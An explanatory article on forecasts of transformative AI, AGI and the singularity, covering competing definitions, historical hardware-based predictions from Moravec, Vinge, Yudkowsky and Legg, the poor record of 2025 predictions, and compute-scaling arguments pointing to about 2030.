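# Forecasts of transformative AI and the singularity: 2025, 2030 or later

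## What exactly is being forecast?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Researchers, company heads, novelists and professional forecasters have published such estimates since at least the 1960s. Some of these estimates were for 2025, which has passed. Most near-term arguments now point to about 2030. People in the field call any such forecast a timeline, whether it is a date mentioned in an interview or a full table of probabilities.

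These forecasts vary in the event they predict. One person who says "2030" may mean a program that can replace software engineers, while another may mean the end of human control over technology.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technical change is so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had talked about accelerating technology in these terms. The computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge gave the word its current sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones essential. He reasoned that such minds would speed up progress, including the creation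 of still more intelligent minds in still less time. He listed AI as one possible route to this point, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Other writers use the word "singularity" differently. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of these debates, cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in the mid-2040s, means a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

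An intelligence explosion is a run of improvement in which AI systems design better AI systems, each step coming faster than the last. The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
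2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at it than people are, and it could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. He declined to speculate about the principles behind the machines that would come after it.

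The second step is close to true by definition, so most of the doubt concerns the third. Each machine could be better than the one before while the gains shrink. If a system improves itself by 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, it never gets much more than 21 percent above where it started. The article *Technological singularity* on Kris Yotam's wiki attributes a historical version of this objection to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. They argue that improvement in a technology tends to speed up and then level off. The article also reports that half of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2017 survey rated the explosion argument "unlikely" or "quite unlikely" to be broadly correct. Good's argument gives a reason to expect acceleration once a certain machine exists, but it includes no rate and no reason to expect that machine in any particular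 year.

### Terms for earlier events

Most researchers who forecast AI pick events that would come before a singularity and that an outsider could check more easily.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Because the definition concerns only effects, a large number of mediocre programs in wide use might qualify, while a brilliant machine that never leaves the laboratory does not.

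Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That is a loose description, and nearly every forecaster tightens it in a different way:

- OpenAI's founding charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work".
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted psychological tests of ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.
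- The organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks defines AGI, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A system could do well by OpenAI's definition and badly by ARC Prize's if it does a job very well but needs far more examples than any person would to learn it.

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the future, using the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term in an earlier survey, but set a much lower bar, requiring only that machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

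Full automation of labour, also from the AI Impacts surveys, is the point when machines could carry out every occupation. This seems close to HLMI, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but the aggregate forecast from the 2023 survey was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues suggest in one place that full automation also requires economic deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's definition, since that concerns only what machines could do. Elsewhere they attribute the 69-year gap to how the question is framed, which seems the better explanation.

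The narrowest of these terms is "automated coder". The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes models of AI progress, uses it to mean AI that can replace the human programmers at an AI company. The group also forecasts a much higher level of capability, at which AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Even for one level of ability, there are several dates to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Economists call the spread of a technology from its builders to the rest of the economy diffusion. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had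 100 million users within two months), so AI may not take as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### An example: a machine that does only desk work

In a hypothetical January 2029, a company finishes a system that does every kind of desk work as well as a good professional, and for less money. It writes software, drafts contracts and analyses experiments. It cannot wire a house or lift a patient, even by controlling a robot. Which of the events has happened?

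| Event | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Yes. Programming is desk work. |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Only if desk work makes up most of the economic value of all work. |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably. The tests concern mental abilities. |
| AGI (ARC Prize) | No, on a strict reading. Physical skills are human skills too, and the system may be a slow learner. |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Only if most professions are desk professions. |
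| HLMI (AI Impacts) | No. The system fails at many tasks. |
| Full automation of labour | No. Electricians and nurses still have work that no machine can do. |
| Transformative AI | Not yet. It depends on how widely people use the system and what follows. |
| Intelligence explosion | Perhaps it has begun. AI research is largely desk work, but it also needs chips and power stations. |
| Singularity | No. People may still be able to foresee and steer what comes next. |

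A forecaster who predicted "AGI by 2030" could claim success in 2029 without proving wrong a colleague who predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, because the two terms can refer to different capabilities.

### What a forecast has to contain

A proper forecast names an event and gives a probability for each year. Here is an invented one for the desk-work system:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
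|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| 2029 | 14% | 28% |
| 2030 | 11% | 39% |
| 2031 | 8% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| Later, or never | 48% | |

The modal date is the single most likely year, here 2029. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that the event has happened, here 2032. The same person could honestly give either year, depending on the question. In AI forecasts the mode often comes before the median, because the event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed by many decades, and those late years make the median later. Even the most likely year can be unlikely, and this forecaster gives only a 14 percent chance that the system will arrive in 2029.

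A conditional forecast gives a probability that applies only if something else is true, for example "50 percent by 2032 if investment keeps growing". Converting it to an ordinary forecast requires the probability that the condition holds and the probability of the outcome if it doesn't. If the forecaster thinks investment is 70 percent likely to keep growing, and gives the system only a 10 percent chance by 2032 otherwise, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 percent. Published dates often depend on a condition like this. Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the current path of investment and improvement persists, and they list things that could interrupt it, such as a technical plateau, tighter credit or new regulation. A forecaster can fairly call a conditional forecast void when the condition fails if they stated the condition beforehand, but adding it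 afterwards is suspicious.

A forecast of just "2030" includes no probability to score, and it is unclear whether the speaker meant "in", "by" or "around" 2030. Scoring a forecast means comparing its probability with what happened. A common method is to square the difference between the two, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70 percent to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2030 scores 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it hasn't arrived by then and 0.09 if it has. Someone who gave 20 percent scores 0.04 if it hasn't arrived and 0.64 if it has.

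Vinge saw part of this problem. Because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years, Vinge gave his forecast in calendar years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast has an end date, but he did not put a probability on "surprised" or give a test for deciding whether the event had occurred.

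Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where members of the public submit probabilities, have to write a concrete test for AGI before they open a question about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a test is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and therefore easier to meet, so these sites probably show earlier dates than surveys that use a broad definition.

### Has AGI already arrived?

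People disagree about whether human-level AI is still in the future. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it already exists. Their standard is the kind of "flexible, general cognitive competence" that Turing had in mind in 1950, and they judge it by behaviour, as people do with one another. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, and the next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that leading language models meet both. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because few humans reach it.

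Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, rejects this for the same generation of systems. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he said they still fell short because they do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic errors in reasoning. In October he still placed AGI two to three years away. His list implies that a general intelligence must keep learning and be consistent. The two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI, because Chen and colleagues consider only what a system can do now, while Hassabis also considers how it learns and how often it fails.

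When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition or a test. Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch briefing, according to the technology columnist M. G. Siegler.

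The word "singularity" was treated the same way in November. After a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The same objection would apply to the desk-work machine. Even a correct proof would show only that a machine can do very hard mathematics, while Vinge's singularity requires that people can no longer foresee what comes next.

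## Who expected it by 2025, and what happened?

The first forecasts of dates around 2025 came from a few researchers and writers who, from the 1970s onward, estimated how much computing a human brain does and used the falling price of chips to work out when a machine could do as much. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had settled on 2025 by about 2000. In 2024 and early 2025, when language models were improving quickly, more people named 2025, including several who ran AI companies.

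### Forecasts from computer hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the comparison for about thirty years. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see through a pair of cameras, but the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that most AI researchers did not consider speed the problem. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

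Moravec tried to calculate how much speed was missing. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and doing that ten times a second takes a billion instructions per second.
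3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.
4. A chart of past computer prices then gives the year in which a machine that fast will cost a given amount.

The third step relies on the rest of the brain computing about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a figure ten times lower. His estimates changed in other ways too:

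| When he made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spend | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
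| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The expected date moved back about 45 years, from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Part of the delay came from higher estimates of the brain's computing power, but much of it came from Moravec's choice of machine. He had realised that nobody would pay for an Apollo programme for AI, so he based his forecast on when computers would become cheap.

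Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who have studied the record of AI predictions, call a forecast a "plan" if it claims that someone who carries out a particular project will succeed. Moravec's 1974 estimate was a plan in this sense. Nobody carried it out, so the estimate was never tested.

People also quote Moravec's hardware dates as dates for human-level AI, though by the late 1990s he usually kept the two separate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

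Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the same hardware trend. He expected the software to be difficult, with "lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that it would probably arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. Vinge also described a 1992 workshop where participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be too slow by a factor of ten billion.

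Moravec's early chart showed the price of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. If computing power per dollar grows at that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes 50. The two minorities were therefore 35 years apart on hardware alone.

In his abstract, Vinge predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which *Deep Dive* (2023), a forum post that revisits the essay, takes to mean 2023. The main text gives a more careful window that runs to the end of 2030, and he kept to it. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome on the same schedule. His forecast has not failed yet, because the window is still open.

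Ray Kurzweil's two famous dates haven't passed either. He expects AI to match people at everything they do in 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expects the singularity, the merger of people with machines, in 2045, and thinks it will multiply human intelligence a billionfold. He too estimated the brain's computing power, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and in 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level in 2023. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

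Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made his early forecasts as a teenager and in his early twenties. He added a feedback loop to the hardware trend. In *Staring into the Singularity*, in a passage quoted by the blogger Papworth, researchers double computing speed every two years until AI systems of human ability take over the research. After two years these systems run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following round in six months, and the one after that in three. The rounds add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years however many doublings there are. His figures for computing speeds and the brain gave a date of 2021. The calculation works only if faster thinking also speeds up everything else that a better chip needs, such as building factories.

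In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human ability. He also had a target date of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The 2005 target was a plan in Armstrong and Sotala's sense, and nobody funded it. The estimates of 2020 and 2021 were ordinary forecasts, and both were wrong. He has since disowned many of his writings from that time.

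### The weak step in the comparison

These forecasters were mostly right about the hardware, but when it arrived, nobody knew how to make it think. In the mid-1980s Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, and several supercomputers were faster than that by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech exceeded that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars. By the end of 2009, according to Legg, a desktop PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10 trillion operations per second on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. Moravec had not expected that much power in a $10,000 machine until 2020 or 2030.

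Yudkowsky later explained the failure using three quantities: the computing power available each year, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. No amount of hardware may be enough if researchers know very little, but if they know a great deal, they may be able to build a mind that needs less computing power than the brain, so it could arrive before the hardware date.

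Yudkowsky also compared computing power with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could first draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and AI programs use computation, and he thinks only this ignorance makes it look sensible to predict AI for the year in which computers match the brain's computing power.

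In Moravec's defence, his forecast is not very sensitive to errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing gets a hundred times cheaper every decade, underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only 15 years. Later work has not narrowed the range of estimates much. A researcher at Open Philanthropy found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, but warned that the science is "very far from settled". Across that range, the date varies by 20 years. However, these calculations don't account for the time people need to discover the right program, which can't be estimated from a chart of chip prices.

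Hardware mattered a great deal for progress. Robots began to manage things like driving long distances in the 1990s, when robotics researchers finally got much faster computers, and Moravec argued that AI in general improves about as fast as researchers get better machines. This is a good reason to expect progress as computing gets cheaper, but it isn't enough to predict how much progress a given machine will bring, which we would need to know to set a date for human-level AI.

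### Shane Legg's forecast of 2025

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

He also had a hardware graph, and it led him to expect supercomputers capable of about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. But he concluded that computing power would probably stop being the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with the search and let researchers use less efficient algorithms.

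He looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. The brain seems to learn from rewards much as some computer programs do, through a method called reinforcement learning, and experts told him they already understood this part fairly well. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was the hard part. Legg doubted neuroscientists would explain it soon, but guessed that machine-learning researchers would build something to fill its role within about ten years. He expected this to be a powerful generative model, one that learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce similar data. Generative models did become central to AI, although his list of candidates did not include the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

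Legg gave a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that this was very confident given that other informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that he had probably not asked a representative group.

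On 31 December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time can't be negative but can be very long. The few very long waits make the mean later than the mode.

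Those two dates are enough to reconstruct the whole forecast. Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16. If *m* is the median waiting time and σ measures the spread, the formulas are:

- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ² is about 0.138 and σ is about 0.372. The median wait is then 13 × e^0.138, or about 14.9 years, which ends just before the start of 2027. A wait of 14 years ends at the close of 2025, and (ln 14 − ln 14.9)/0.372 is about −0.17. The chance of arrival by then is 43 percent, the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. The same calculation with 18 years gives the chance by the start of 2030.

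| Question about Legg's forecast | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which year is the most likely? | 2025 |
| By when is there an even chance? | About the start of 2027 |
| What is the average date? | 2028 |
| What is the chance by the end of 2025? | 43% |
| What is the chance by the start of 2030? | 69% |
| If it has not arrived by the end of 2025, by when is there an even chance? | About the middle of 2030 |

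Counting from the start of 2011 gives the same percentages. Placing the mode and mean in the middle of their years, instead of at the start, lowers both percentages by three or four points.

Someone summarizing this forecast could honestly write "2025", "2028" or even "probably before 2030". The last row of the table matters most now. A person who held Legg's view in 2011, learned nothing else about AI and then saw 2025 pass would have a new median of about 2030. Some of the shift in forecasts from 2025 to 2030 can therefore happen without any new argument.

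The forecast gave a 57 percent chance that human-level AI would take longer than 2025, so it did not fail that year. Its squared error at the end of 2025 is about 0.19, compared with 1 for someone who was certain of arrival. Legg did not claim that human-level AI had arrived. He later gave even odds by 2028 for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

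His own answers were not entirely consistent. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His log-normal distribution reaches 90 percent by about the start of 2036, some 14 years earlier. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, lists 2018 as the interview's predicted arrival date and marks the prediction incorrect. But he gave only a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2018, which means he thought it would probably come later, if at all.

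At the end of 2011, Legg made the more specific prediction that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, AI programs had each of these abilities separately, but apparently nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled text, images and robot control, came close in 2022, so the prediction was about three years early.

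### Elon Musk's dates

Musk has named 2025 several times, with a slightly different claim each time:

- In 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years", according to Boys Who Cried AI.
- On 13 March 2024 he posted on X that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The Boys Who Cried AI entry for this post includes a second prediction, that by 2029 AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined.
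- In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025, as reported by Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.
- In the same interview he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* quotes this answer, which runs to April 2026.

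By the end of 2025, AI was better than nearly everyone at some very hard things. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Gemini 3 Pro led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, with 37.2 percent. But GPT-5 had scored only 57 percent on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and AI systems still had the weaknesses that Demis Hassabis listed in April 2026, such as losing track of long tasks.

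An AI that is smarter than any single human would have to be better overall than the best people, and systems with those weaknesses were not. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, judges Musk's March post "mostly false", though Taylor notes in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. "Smarter" could mean better on average or better at everything. In 2025 Musk chose the stricter meaning and gave himself another year, predicting a superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything", possibly that year and otherwise "next year for sure".

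### Other claims about 2025

The programmer Victor Taelin made a much clearer claim in 2024. He was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. This is an odd definition of AGI, but it can be tested. Taylor marks the claim false. In 2025 Taelin said AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

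Several other forecasts were just as clearly wrong. One forecaster expected a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice what the best model achieved. Another thought that a better version of Manus, an AI agent released in 2025, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none solved any of these famous mathematical problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 holds up, an AI from a different company helped to solve one of them about a year later.

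Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The six-month deadline fell in September. Taylor calls the prediction "false in the relevant sense" and reasonably rejects a simple count of lines, because AI can write most of the lines while a person still makes most of the decisions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks well-known predictions, also counts it as a miss. Amodei did not say in that sentence whose code he meant, so a company where AI wrote nearly everything would not prove him right about the whole industry.

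A few technical predictions came true slightly late. In 2024 a commentator known as teortaxesTex thought people could have a model as good as OpenAI's o3 that fitted into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor found that the Chinese company DeepSeek reached about this level in the fourth quarter. Forecasts like this, which extend a measured trend by a few months, are much easier to get nearly right than a date for human-level AI.

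In his best-known claim about 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the start of that year that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, might join the workforce during the year and noticeably change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, but "too vague" seems a better verdict. He said only that it might happen, and he did not specify how much work an agent must do to have joined the workforce or how large a change would be noticeable. Taylor's list includes a clearer statement he made in 2025, that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, so the events of 2025 do not test this forecast.

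A forecast can also be graded on the wrong measure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The ledger lists this forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. His advice was bad, since hospitals still needed radiologists and were short of them. But the number of radiologists doesn't measure whether software could read scans more accurately than they could by 2021, which was the reason Hinton gave.

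The overall record looks poor. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. By September 2026, the ledger listed five predictions as settled and one of those as a hit. The hit was an Olympiad gold medal for AI by 2025, the subject of a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. But neither list is a fair sample of forecasters. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and Taylor points out that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable claims about the next year or two.

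Most of the wrong predictions on Taylor's list overestimated what AI would do. The one prediction she marks correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. He had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on a list of tasks for testing AI by 2027, and he expected no system to manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor herself expected too little of AI. In 2023 she gave an awkward puzzle about arranging repeated words in a 20-word sequence, and predicted that in 2025 AI would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She now says she underestimated how much language models would improve, especially the ones that work through a problem before they answer.

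## Why do so many arguments arrive at about 2030?

Most of the detailed forecasts of about 2030 come from two arguments. The first is that AI companies have been increasing their computing power, spending and research staff too fast to continue much past 2030, so a breakthrough is more likely in the next few years than in any similar period afterwards. The second extends a measured trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Forecasters now have about seven years of measurements of what AI systems can do as their makers use more computing power, whereas Moravec had to guess how much thinking a given computer could do.

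### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, connects Moravec's forecasts with the present ones. Moravec asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) asked when someone could afford to train a transformative system, which takes far more computation than running one. The model has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, performs 10²⁴ in total. At the other extreme, she put the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution at about 10⁴¹.
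2. Lower that figure every year, because researchers find algorithms that need less computation.
3. Estimate how many operations a company could buy each year, from the price of chips and the most it would spend on one training run.
4. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the chance that the third figure exceeds the second.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec's comparison with the brain applies here too. Cotra spread her probability over the comparisons and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, because neural networks had kept improving as they grew and she was now considering an easier target, AI that could automate most AI research.

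The newer argument about inputs still covers algorithms, chips and money, as Cotra's did, but it compares models with earlier models instead of with biology. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4, from 2023, did better than most school leavers on college entrance exams. If companies can repeat the increase in computing power between the two, they might get a similar improvement.

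### How fast the inputs have grown

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, examined whether companies could keep increasing the compute used to train AI models. It found that this compute was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone use doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s.

More recent figures for computing and spending come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its research, and from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the companies with the largest data centres:

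| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | About 4× a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 3× a year |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide | About 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× a year |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× a year |
| Capital spending of the largest data-centre companies | 1.7× in 2025, 1.9× in 2026 |
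| OpenAI's staff | From about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025 |

Newer algorithms need less computation to get the same result. Multiplying this yearly gain in efficiency by the yearly growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute", which is about twelvefold a year at these rates. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 250,000-fold, close to the usual estimate for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

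None of this growth can continue for long. Two more tenfold increases in staff would give OpenAI 300,000 employees. Research also gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, so a field needs ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. If the number of capable researchers has to double every one to three years, companies will run out of people to hire.

### The limits on power, chips and data

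In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Expected supply for one training run | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
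| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, or delay, limits how fast a model can be trained. Training involves a long series of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so beyond some point extra chips don't make it finish sooner.

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach about that figure by then, so on these estimates the trend could last until 2030 but not much longer.

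Power seemed likely to run short first. The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 using 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. However, chips should become about four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic should double the efficiency again, and a run could last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama did, or about 6 gigawatts. An aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive kinds of factory, uses about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written a year later with the American electricity research institute EPRI, gave a similar answer. In its summary of that work, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

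Power has since become less of a worry. The 2024 study estimated that about 30 gigawatts would be available for all American AI data centres in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had already reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that most people overestimate how much of an obstacle power is in the United States.

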